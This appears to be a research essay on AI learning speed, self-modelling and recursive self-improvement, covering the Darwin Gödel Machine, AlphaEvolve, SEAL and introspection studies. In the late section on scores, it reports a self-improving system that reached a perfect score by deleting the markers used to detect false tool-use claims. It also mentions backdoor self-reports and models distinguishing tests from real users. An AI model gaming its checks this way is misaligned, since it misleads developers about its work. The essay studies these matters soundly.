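Language models take this approach furthest. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 12 trillion words. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on as little text as a child gets, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3.1 was therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

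This means the model learns very inefficiently from its data, although a child also sees and touches the things people talk about, and gets answers to its questions. The model does learn very quickly, however. Its training took 89 days, according to Epoch AI. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read the same amount of text.

According to Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020, GPT-4 took 95 days in 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 took 90 days in 2025. Grok 3's training used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4's in slightly less time. The table's newest entry is from July 2025, so the table doesn't cover the leading models of 2026.

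In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI estimates that training time for the leading ones has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about 9 months, perhaps around 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029, because beyond that length a developer would do better to start later with faster chips and better methods. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique of an earlier version of Epoch's model of training length, finds that two of that version's assumptions are false, though most of its upper limits fit the training runs so far.

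Developers choose how long to train by weighing the cost of more chips against the delay, so even a nine-month run would not show that learning has to take nine months. A developer in a hurry can shorten the run by buying more chips, until the work can't be divided among any more of them.

The content of the training matters as much as its length. Text records what people have found out about the world. A model has to capture something about how a machine works to predict the next line of its repair manual, and some chemistry helps it predict the end of a lab report. During pretraining, the system therefore learns a model of the world from human records before it takes any action.

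By the time a language model takes its first action, it has already been trained on text about computer networks, laboratories, office politics and warfare. This is a serious problem for the picture of an AI as a newborn in a laboratory. Bieger and colleagues argued that programmers could not write even a child's knowledge into a system. They were probably right about writing it by hand, but a model can learn it from text. The model does go through a naive phase, but this happens during pretraining, when it only predicts text and cannot misbehave in any way that would be easy to recognise. Developers can test copies saved during those months, but the early ones may be too weak to reveal much.

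A pretrained model can know a lot about the world and still need practice at a particular job. Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a Google model that had learned from much more text and many more images than Dreamer 4, to imitate the Minecraft players. It did better than a program trained from scratch, but it made iron pickaxes in only 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4.

### Ten years in nine hours

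A person who needs ten years of practice has to wait ten years, but software can copy itself and divide the practice among the copies. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so 10,000 copies could finish in 8.76 hours if they can pool what they learn and nothing has to happen in sequence. AlphaZero came close to this ideal because games of chess don't depend on one another and a computer can simulate the rules perfectly.

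The need for sequence quickly spoils the result. Let $H$ be the total hours of experience, $N$ the number of copies and $s$ the share of the experience that has to happen in order. The clock time is then

$$T = H\left(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\right)$$

If 1% of the ten years has to happen in order, the time needed is about 885 hours, or 37 days, instead of nine hours. Adding copies can't reduce it below 876 hours.

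Some steps must happen in order because events in the world take time. Ten thousand copies of an AI system that plant tomatoes on the same afternoon must still wait until summer to find out which plants grew best. Other steps must happen in order because each lesson builds on earlier ones. The robot in *DayDreamer* learned to roll over in 5 minutes and to walk in an hour. If sixty such robots had each moved for one minute and pooled their recordings only afterwards, the resulting hour of data would have covered only robots lying on their backs. The copies would have to pool their lessons continually, so that each could start from what the others had just learned.

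Experience also goes out of date as the learner improves, because recordings of a clumsy player are a poor guide to the situations a good player will meet. Ye and colleagues measured this in an Atari game by checking EfficientZero's estimates of how many points it would go on to score. The average error was 0.66 when the estimates relied on recordings from early in training and 0.44 when they relied on the most recent ones. Using the world model to update old recordings reduced the errors to 0.57 and 0.40, a slightly smaller difference.

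Copies can also waste time learning the same thing. If 10,000 of them toss the same biased coin, their combined estimate of its bias is only 100 times as accurate as one copy's. They learn faster when they face different situations, but someone has to provide those situations. Software can practise programming or mathematics on thousands of problems at once, but 10,000 copies need 10,000 robot arms to practise with them at the same time. A simulator avoids this expense, but the copies also learn the simulator's errors.

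The nine-hour figure is therefore realistic for games, mathematics and much of programming, where tests are quick and mostly independent. It is far too low for farming, medicine or running a company. This weakens the argument that learning time protects developers, since programming is the skill that matters most for self-modification.

### How accurate are the models?

A system that learns quickly might learn something false. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated turn-by-turn routes between real pick-up and drop-off points and trained GPT-2-type models to predict the next turn. Some models were trained only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random disturbances, and some on random journeys. The models were given no map, but a perfect predictor would have to track the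 taxi's location and which streets met there.

The models found valid routes between intersections, and usually the shortest ones. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that each model's routes implied, it bore little resemblance to Manhattan. Vafa told MIT's news service that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets.

Testing a model on one turn at a time can hide such errors, because most turns are possible at most intersections. A better test compares two routes that end in different places. If a taxi can turn left at the end of one route but not the other, the model should give a left turn a reasonable probability only in the first case. A model that treats the two places alike does not correctly represent the taxi's location.

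In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. The researchers then trained it briefly to predict the force acting on the planet. If the model had already been using something like Newton's law of gravity, under which halving the distance makes the force four times as strong, it should have needed only a few examples to get the rest right. Instead, the formula that best described its answers made no physical sense.

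Good predictions don't require the right explanation. Johannes Kepler described the shape of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them with gravity. The explanation matters when someone asks a new kind of question, such as how a comet or a spacecraft will move.

The taxi result is consistent with the theorem that general agents must have accurate world models. The theorem applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of long-term goals, and a route finder that fails when a few streets close is not such an agent. Together, the two results suggest that a system can do impressively well at familiar tasks with a poor world model, but will need a better one before it can cope with disruption.

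Vafa and colleagues trained their models only on routes or orbits, while large language models are also trained on street guides and physics textbooks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the same taxi rides to test a training method in which models predict several steps ahead instead of one. Its models had 12 layers, like the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Experiments on this scale can show that a training method produces bad maps, but not that the largest models of 2026 have them.

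The Minecraft experiments show that a similar fault can be reduced. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside the predictions of several world models, trying tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat. In an earlier model called Oasis, the player would place a few blocks and a large structure they hadn't built would appear. Oasis was predicting what players usually do instead of the results of this player's actions. The player completed 5 of 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 of 16 in Dreamer 4. But Dreamer 4 could take only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

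Inaccurate world models support the claim that a system needs more time before it can redesign itself competently, especially if the redesign puts it in unfamiliar situations. But they also support the other side of the argument, because they mean that developers can't judge a system's world model by how well it does ordinary tasks.

### What systems retain after deployment

Unlike an employee, a language model normally doesn't remember a mistake it made the day before. Developers usually keep its weights fixed after release, so a conversation doesn't change the model itself. During the conversation, the model can use everything in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Afterward, the experience is lost unless someone has kept a record.

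Developers can get around this by letting the model write notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's name or the cause of last week's crash. They are less useful for skills, because reading about how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, is not enough to learn to do it.

One alternative is to keep training the model as it works, which researchers call continual learning. A major obstacle is that the same weights store many abilities, so changing them to improve one can damage others. The robot in *DayDreamer* could learn to deal with pushes in 10 minutes because its training never stopped, but it had only one task and so had little to forget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on how quickly AI systems are improving, lists continual learning among the open problems and says that progress on such problems could make models useful enough to speed up AI research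 meaningfully.

For now, this limits how quickly a system can benefit from parallel experience. Millions of copies of a model may work on the same day, each discovering something useful, but none of them learns what the others found. Developers can collect the records and train the next version on them, but that version learns the lessons together, months later.

This delay helps developers. A model with fixed weights is the same model they tested, apart from its notes and current input, and they can examine the next version before they release it. If researchers solve continual learning, copies could share what they learn within hours, and a system might change substantially between safety tests.

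## How does a system come to model itself, and how accurately?

A system can know a lot about the world but little about itself, and it can know itself in some ways but not in others. For example, a hiker about to jump across a stream has some idea of how long her legs are, how far she can jump, how far she is from help if she breaks an ankle, and how nervous she feels. She may be right about the length of her legs but badly misjudge how far she can jump.

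An AI system's self-model can cover its body or code, its abilities, its situation and what happens inside it while it works. Its situation includes which system it is, and whether its developers are training it, are testing it or have released it to the public. Researchers have studied knowledge of the body in robots, and the rest mainly in language models.

### How a robot learns the shape of its body

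Engineers normally give a robot a model of its body. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to work one out for itself. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body was tilting, but its software had no information about how the limbs were connected.

The robot first made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then produced 15 candidate models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way. Very different bodies can fit a single movement, so the software next searched for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most. For example, a motor might move a leg on the ground in some candidates and a limb in the air in others. Running that motor on the real robot will tip it noticeably only if the motor moves a leg on the ground. After the robot made the chosen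 movement, the software adjusted the candidates to fit the new recording as well, and repeated the process until the robot had made 16 movements.

In 30 attempts, the software found the right arrangement of limbs 13 times, compared with 7 or 8 times when the movements were random. The robot couldn't check its models against the truth. Its best clue was whether they agreed with one another, but agreement was only moderately related to accuracy.

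The robot used the best model from these attempts to plan a way of walking, then moved forward, though not exactly as predicted. It needed only 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulations, whereas learning this by physical trial and error would have taken hundreds or thousands of tests. When the researchers shortened one of its legs to 9.7 cm, its estimate of the new length was off by an average of 2.2 cm, or about a fifth, but its self-model was still accurate enough for it to find a new way to move forward.

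Later robots used neural networks instead of simulated bodies as their self-models. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a robot arm that Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson built at Columbia University. The arm made about 1,000 random movements, and after less than 35 hours of training its self-model was accurate to about 4 cm. It picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone. Feedback can make up for a poor self-model, as long as mistakes are small enough to correct.

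In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues surrounded a robot arm with five depth cameras and trained a network to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space at given joint angles. The model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. In simulated tests, 92 of the 95 paths it planned around an obstacle avoided a collision.

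Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reports that the robot arm took about three hours to learn a model of itself. But Chen and colleagues recorded 7,888 poses of the real arm at about 8 seconds each, which comes to about 17.5 hours.

Updating the model was much quicker. When the researchers disconnected a motor, the software needed only one scan to identify the fault. It searched for the joint angles that would produce the shape in the scan, and the angle it found for one joint was always about 90 degrees, whatever the command. The model then needed 50 new scans and about 8 minutes of training to match the damaged arm.

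Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera and collected 12,000 images. They made the task easier by painting the arms black and blue and filming them against a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) treats this dependence on clean images as a weakness, and adds steps to remove noise and pick the robot out of a cluttered scene. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) puts the camera on a legged robot, which learned to walk from its own view and could detect damage when its movements didn't match its predictions.

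A soft robotic wrist made of plastic lattices adapted fastest. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) cut the wrist with scissors, melted parts of it and glued it back together, and it adapted in under a minute each time. With their method, the wrist's estimates of the forces acting on it had 90% less error.

This speed depended on about six hours of earlier recordings from intact and damaged lattices. The researchers listed 54 ways to damage a lattice, which give more than 26,000 combinations if up to three occur at once. That was far too many to record, so the software learned from a small sample and treated any new damage as a mixture of kinds it had already learned. After an injury it only had to calculate the proportions, without retraining its networks. As with the video-trained robots in the previous section, most of the learning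 happened beforehand, some of it on other bodies.

All of these bodies were simple; the Columbia arms had four joints each. But a program's "body" is its code, which it can read if developers give it access, without having to move around and watch what happens. Its weights are harder to understand. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them, and neither the model nor anyone else could predict its behavior just by reading a complete list of the numbers.

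### What a language model has read and what it has learned about itself

A language model can learn about AI long before it learns about itself. Its pretraining text includes papers, news and fiction about AI, so it can explain how language models work without being able to identify which one it is. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained a lot of text from ChatGPT.

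In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of knowledge with a new set of more than 13,000 questions and tasks, the Situational Awareness Dataset. It tests whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises its own writing, predicts its own answers, and can tell whether a message comes from a test or a real user. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human comparison score on some tasks.

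Models that had received further training as assistants did better on the test than the same models after pretraining alone, but no better on tests of general knowledge. This suggests that pretraining supplies the facts about AI, and later training teaches the model that some of them apply to it. The test is old, however, and newer models have had far more text about language models to learn from.

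A model can score well at predicting its own behaviour without looking inward, because an outsider could learn the same facts by watching it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed *Looking Inward* to distinguish introspection from this kind of learning. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They then trained a different model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If both models had only the records to go on, the more capable one should have predicted better.

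Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions largely changed to match. These results are good evidence that models have some private access to how they will behave. But the best predictions were still wrong about half the time, and the method failed on more complex tasks.

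*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that models can describe learned behaviours that their training data never described. The researchers trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code. Afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, or said that their code was insecure. Some could also report that they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, although they usually couldn't name the trigger. Training that changes a model's behaviour can therefore also update its self-model, with no separate period of self-study.

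Models are less reliable about their abilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions matched their accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Longer tasks are harder to judge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Most could still tell which tasks they were more likely to complete, but several became more overconfident as they worked through a task that, like redesigning an AI system, had many steps.

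Researchers can't test whether a model knows its own internal state unless they know that state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this by creating the state. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a Claude model, added the pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. Models with only pretraining did badly, which again suggests that later training matters.

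A model's account of its own thinking can also come straight from its training text. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match what they had traced.

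The models in these experiments could write software and explain difficult science even though their self-models were poor. The results therefore don't support the idea that a system needs an accurate self-model before it can do anything impressive. The experiments used models from 2022 to 2025, and later ones may have more accurate self-models.

### Why a self-model can't be complete

More training won't remove every gap in a system's self-model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The player can, in principle, hold the whole game in mind, but the agent can't hold a complete model of its world, because that model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. The self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, which would leave no room for anything else.

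A program can get around part of this problem because it can contain or look up its complete source code. But it can have the code without knowing what the code will do. The surest way to find out which move a chess program will choose is to run it, which takes as long as choosing the move. To predict itself more quickly, a system has to use a simplified model, which will sometimes be wrong.

A prediction can also change what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Similarly, a student's prediction that she will fail an exam can turn out wrong because it makes her study harder.

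Even perfect self-knowledge would cause trouble. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and knows itself so well that it is certain to take the $10. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $5. The usual rule for conditional probability gives

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{take } \$5) = \frac{P(\text{result and take } \$5)}{P(\text{take } \$5)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

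which has no meaning. Some agents that reason by logical proof do worse and take the $5. They prove that taking the $10 would get them nothing, which is true in formal logic only because they never take it.

An agent that can't hold a full model of its world also loses some of the guarantees of learning theory. The best bounds on Solomonoff's predictor assume that the right program is among those it considers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without this assumption, a learner can still predict about as well as the best program it considers, but it may be badly wrong about hidden causes. A system might therefore predict its own behaviour quite well while being wrong about what produces it, as Claude is when it explains how it does arithmetic.

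A self-model can leave out detail and still be accurate about what it covers, just as people can plan a drive to a new city without planning every turn of the steering wheel. Chen and colleagues' self-model took up only 1.1 megabytes because it represented the arm's shape but not its wiring, its motors or the network itself.

### Learning to predict the value of an improvement

Self-improvement makes prediction harder, because the system has to predict something more capable than itself. An agent deciding whether to get more computing power would ideally predict how it would use that power, but it can't calculate what a faster version of itself would calculate, at least not before the opportunity has passed.

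Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes that the agent should learn the answer from experience. It looks back at each past action and calculates how well things went afterwards. If $u_j$ is how good step $j$ was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ again makes later steps count less, the value of the action at step $i$, as seen from step $t$, is

$$\text{value}_i = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

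Recent actions have had less time to produce results, and the denominator corrects for this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action followed by 0.5 at every step has a value of 5, whether 3 or 300 steps have passed.

The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations, and looks for a short program that explains the whole record. This program is a model of both the world and the agent's own calculations of value. Suppose results rose from a steady 0.5 to a steady 0.6 after earlier purchases of computer chips. The model can learn that buying chips raises the value from 5 to 6. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted value, without simulating its faster successor.

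Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose strength depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead they search. Programmers can therefore estimate how well a deeper-searching version will play before they build it. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015), the agent can also learn from watching other agents improve, because a short program will tend to explain their improvements and the agent's own in the same way.

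The approach works only as well as the past predicts the future. Adding more chips may well have the same effect as before, but the agent has no record of how a new kind of architecture performs. Hibbard accepts that an agent with limited history and computing power will learn only an approximate model of itself. The computing power needed to find the best model grows exponentially with the length of the record, so a real agent would have to use a cruder one. He expects safety claims about such agents to rest on statistical confidence instead of proof.

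### Why a system can't prove its successor safe

Some researchers have hoped for proof anyway. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted part of the agent suggests a different action, along with a proof that the expected result is at least as good. A simple checker examines the proof, and if the checker finds a mistake, the agent takes the default action. Even a badly flawed untrusted part could then do no harm, provided that the agent's description of the world is right and its axioms never prove anything false.

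Suppose the suggestion is that the agent build a successor with the same design. The successor will either take the default action or do something that it has proved to be at least as good, so it can't do worse than the default as long as whatever it proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms as the agent, the agent has to prove that its own axioms can be trusted.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. With $\Box P$ meaning "there is a proof of $P$", it states that

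$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

If a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would imply $P$, it can already prove $P$. This applies to every $P$, including "0 = 1", so a system that could prove that all of its own proofs are correct could also prove this falsehood, and its proofs would be worthless. Because of this *Löbian obstacle*, an agent with consistent axioms can't use a proof that its successor's proofs are all correct to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if that successor is obviously safe.

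Simply telling the agent to trust its successors causes a different problem. Imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its future self will either press it or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

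One partial solution is to start an agent with stronger axioms and give each successor slightly weaker ones, which its predecessor can vouch for. But an agent that starts seven levels up can approve only seven rewrites. Another method allows endless rewrites, but works only for claims of a restricted form, such as "the system will not have destroyed the world by time $t$", for every $t$.

Hibbard thinks the obstacle comes from assuming infinities unnecessarily. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about $10^{120}$ bits of information, and when there are only finitely many possibilities, an agent can in principle settle any question by checking them all. This is correct but of little practical help, because no agent inside the universe could check that many cases. He is more convincing when he says that real agents will have more trouble with inaccurate models and limited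 time and memory than with logic.

The obstacle limits what a system can prove about its successor, but not how accurately it can predict what the successor will do. Test results might justify 99.9% confidence in a claim the system can't prove. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world, but note that a system based on probabilities ran into almost the same procrastination paradox. In practice, the obstacle would hold back only a system that required proof. A system that accepted good test results could redesign itself even if it had misjudged itself.

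## Must a system understand itself before it can redesign itself?

One premise of the argument for calm is that a system needs an accurate model of itself before it can competently redesign itself. Whether it needs one depends on how it chooses its changes. The most demanding method is to accept only changes it can prove are improvements.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and may start out bad at it. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than leaving the program alone. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace the whole program, including the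 searcher.

If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine faster but delete its proof searcher. If further searching is likely to be worth more than the extra speed, the machine can't prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best one available, given its axioms and resources.

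The designers have to write those axioms. They must describe the machine exactly, including how every hardware instruction changes the computer's memory and what the initial program is. They must also specify what resources computing uses and what counts as reward. The axioms must describe the surroundings too, but this description can be vague, and might state only that the surroundings follow some computable set of probabilities.

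The Gödel machine therefore needs an accurate self-model but spends no time learning it, because the designers install it before they switch the machine on. The delay comes from the search for proofs. If the searcher tried every proof in order of length, the search time would grow exponentially with the proof's length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries programs that generate proofs, and can reach some long proofs much sooner.

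Even so, the Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. People often adopt unproven improvements by trying them out, though Schmidhuber argues that they can't do much with such improvements either. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes, a practical version of the machine stayed out of reach until powerful language models arrived, and later researchers replaced the proofs with tests.

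### Learning first and acting later

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a design that learns about the world before it acts. A powerful AI has to know what people value to act safely, but only a powerful AI could learn this accurately. The design was meant to solve this problem.

His solution uses two agents. The first watches people and physical objects for a period that its designers set, and takes no actions. Since an agent learns little about the effects of actions if nobody acts, many separate AI systems, safe and of roughly human ability, talk to people in its place. At the end of the period, the first agent looks for the program $q$ that best explains the recorded history $h$:

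$$\text{best model} = \underset{q}{\arg\max}\; P(h \mid q) \times 4^{-|q|}$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce that history, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. An extra bit is worth including only if it makes the history more than four times as likely. The agent then reports the program. The history is complete before the search begins, so the report cannot alter it. Hibbard proves that this agent will do nothing except report the best model accurately.

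The second agent acts in the world and uses the model to work out what people want. It shows simulated versions of real people a possible future, asks each of them to rate it from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings, with extra credit for raising low ones. It relies on people's values as they were when the designers created it, because otherwise it could raise its score by changing people to be easier to please. Hibbard doesn't claim to have proved that the second agent is safe.

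The first stage resembles the infancy described in the argument for calm, but it exists only because Hibbard included it in his design. A different developer could end it after a week, or connect an agent with a poor model to the internet on its first day. Hibbard thinks the greater danger comes from countries and companies using AI to compete with one another, and competition gives them a good reason to cut the first stage short. Even in Hibbard's design, the second agent keeps revising its model after it starts to act, perhaps at every step.

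The design also assumes that safe, human-level AI systems are available. The first agent learns a model mainly of people and their surroundings, so the second agent wouldn't necessarily learn from it how to rewrite its own code.

### Testing changes instead of predicting their effects

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that a system prove a change will help before making it. They argue that such a proof is impossible for most changes to a modern AI system. For example, a new tool for running tests might help one language model and hinder another.

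They started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a Python program that gave the model instructions and tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could view or replace whole files. The agent could rewrite the Python program, but the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stayed the same. Each round had five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents.
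2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

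The software picks parents at random, but gives each agent a weight. If $a$ is the share of tasks the agent has solved and $n$ is the number of working agents it has already produced, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has produced nine working agents has a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 for an agent that solves only 20% but has produced none. The system therefore keeps choosing weak agents that it hasn't explored. This proved useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

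After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A human programmer might have suggested many of the improvements, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having another model pick the best.

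The system had some knowledge of itself. It could read its own code, and the researchers gave o1 a short description of the code's structure. But it was bad at predicting the effects of its changes. Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The software discarded the rest and carried on, so the mistakes wasted time and money but did no lasting harm.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. This version reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 percentage points gained didn't depend on the system getting better at changing itself. The researchers report repeating the full experiment only on Polyglot, where three runs gave similar results, so the exact split on SWE-bench may be partly luck.

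### Changing the training process

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model, but similar methods can also speed up or alter training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves programs whose results a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores each new version. Language models suggest changes, and the best working versions go into a database and become starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a population of programs that evolves through repeated generation and selection.

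Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to make one part of the software that trains its Gemini models run 23% faster, which it says cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to suggest changes, so it helped speed up training for the models it relies on. The gain was small and would save less than a day in a 90-day training run. But AlphaEvolve didn't need an accurate self-model to achieve it, because the evaluator only had to check that the new code gave the right answers and measure how long it took.

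People still had to decide what to measure, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) went further in *Self-Adapting Language Models* and let a model help change its own weights. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a new text, and the model uses it to write its own training material, such as a list of facts that follow from the text. The model then trains on this material and takes a test. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of material that lead to better results.

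In one experiment, a model answered questions about a passage it could no longer access. It got 32.7% right before any training and 47% after training on notes it had written itself. Training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised the score to 46.3%. The smaller model had learned what kind of notes helped it without anyone explaining why they helped. But as it learned new passages, it tended to forget earlier ones.

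SEAL is also less free to redesign itself than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model can choose only its training material and a few settings, while the procedure that updates the weights stays fixed. Similarly, a person who writes her own revision notes can choose what to study but not how her memory works.

### What newer systems can change

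The Darwin Gödel Machine rates agents by their own scores, which is a weakness because a good coding agent may be a poor starting point for further improvements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide its search. It scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified in its developers' tests, compared with 53.3% for the best rival, and needed less than half as much processor time.

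The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping its archive, but some systems can edit more of their own design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and that this improved its performance in more than one field. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, builds and changes its own tools while working on a software problem, so it doesn't need a separate search before it can modify itself.

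Showing that such gains build on one another is harder. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system that changed the software around the language model Kimi K3, raising the number of tasks completed from 69 to 79 out of 89. The changes included better ways of retrying failed steps and detecting when the agent was stuck in a loop. But the article notes that nobody showed that the improved system was better at finding its next improvement. It also describes HarnessOpt-Bench, which tests such changes on tasks hidden from the system that made the changes. Over 111 runs with five models, the results varied sharply across models and tasks.

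### What a score can miss

All these systems need a reliable score for each new version. Without one, the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have identified better agents, except perhaps by relying on a detailed model of itself. It is easy to score code on its speed or on whether it passes a test, but much harder to score a system's judgement or how it will behave without supervision.

A system can also learn to get a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these claims. The researchers spotted this by looking at the code, but a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the problem was solved.

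Gains don't always carry over to a new language model, either. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored even higher when the researchers switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaching 59.5% against 19% for the original agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had worked with the model o3-mini, scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly better than the original agent's 35.6%. It had probably learned to make up for weaknesses that o3-mini had and Claude didn't.

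The unchanged language model also limits how much the system can improve. Better tools helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet use what it already knew, but they couldn't make its reasoning much better. Zhang and colleagues hope that later systems will rewrite the code that trains the model, which would remove this limit but make every test far more expensive.

### The case for self-knowledge

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, offer a better argument for the premise than the one about proof. They complain that researchers usually ask whether a system can prove that a given change is safe and beneficial, and ignore the more important question of how the system comes up with a good change. They think it has to learn this through experience, guided by teachers who repeatedly test what it understands. Thórisson also co-wrote *Safe Baby AGI*, which shares the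 idea of raising an AI from infancy.

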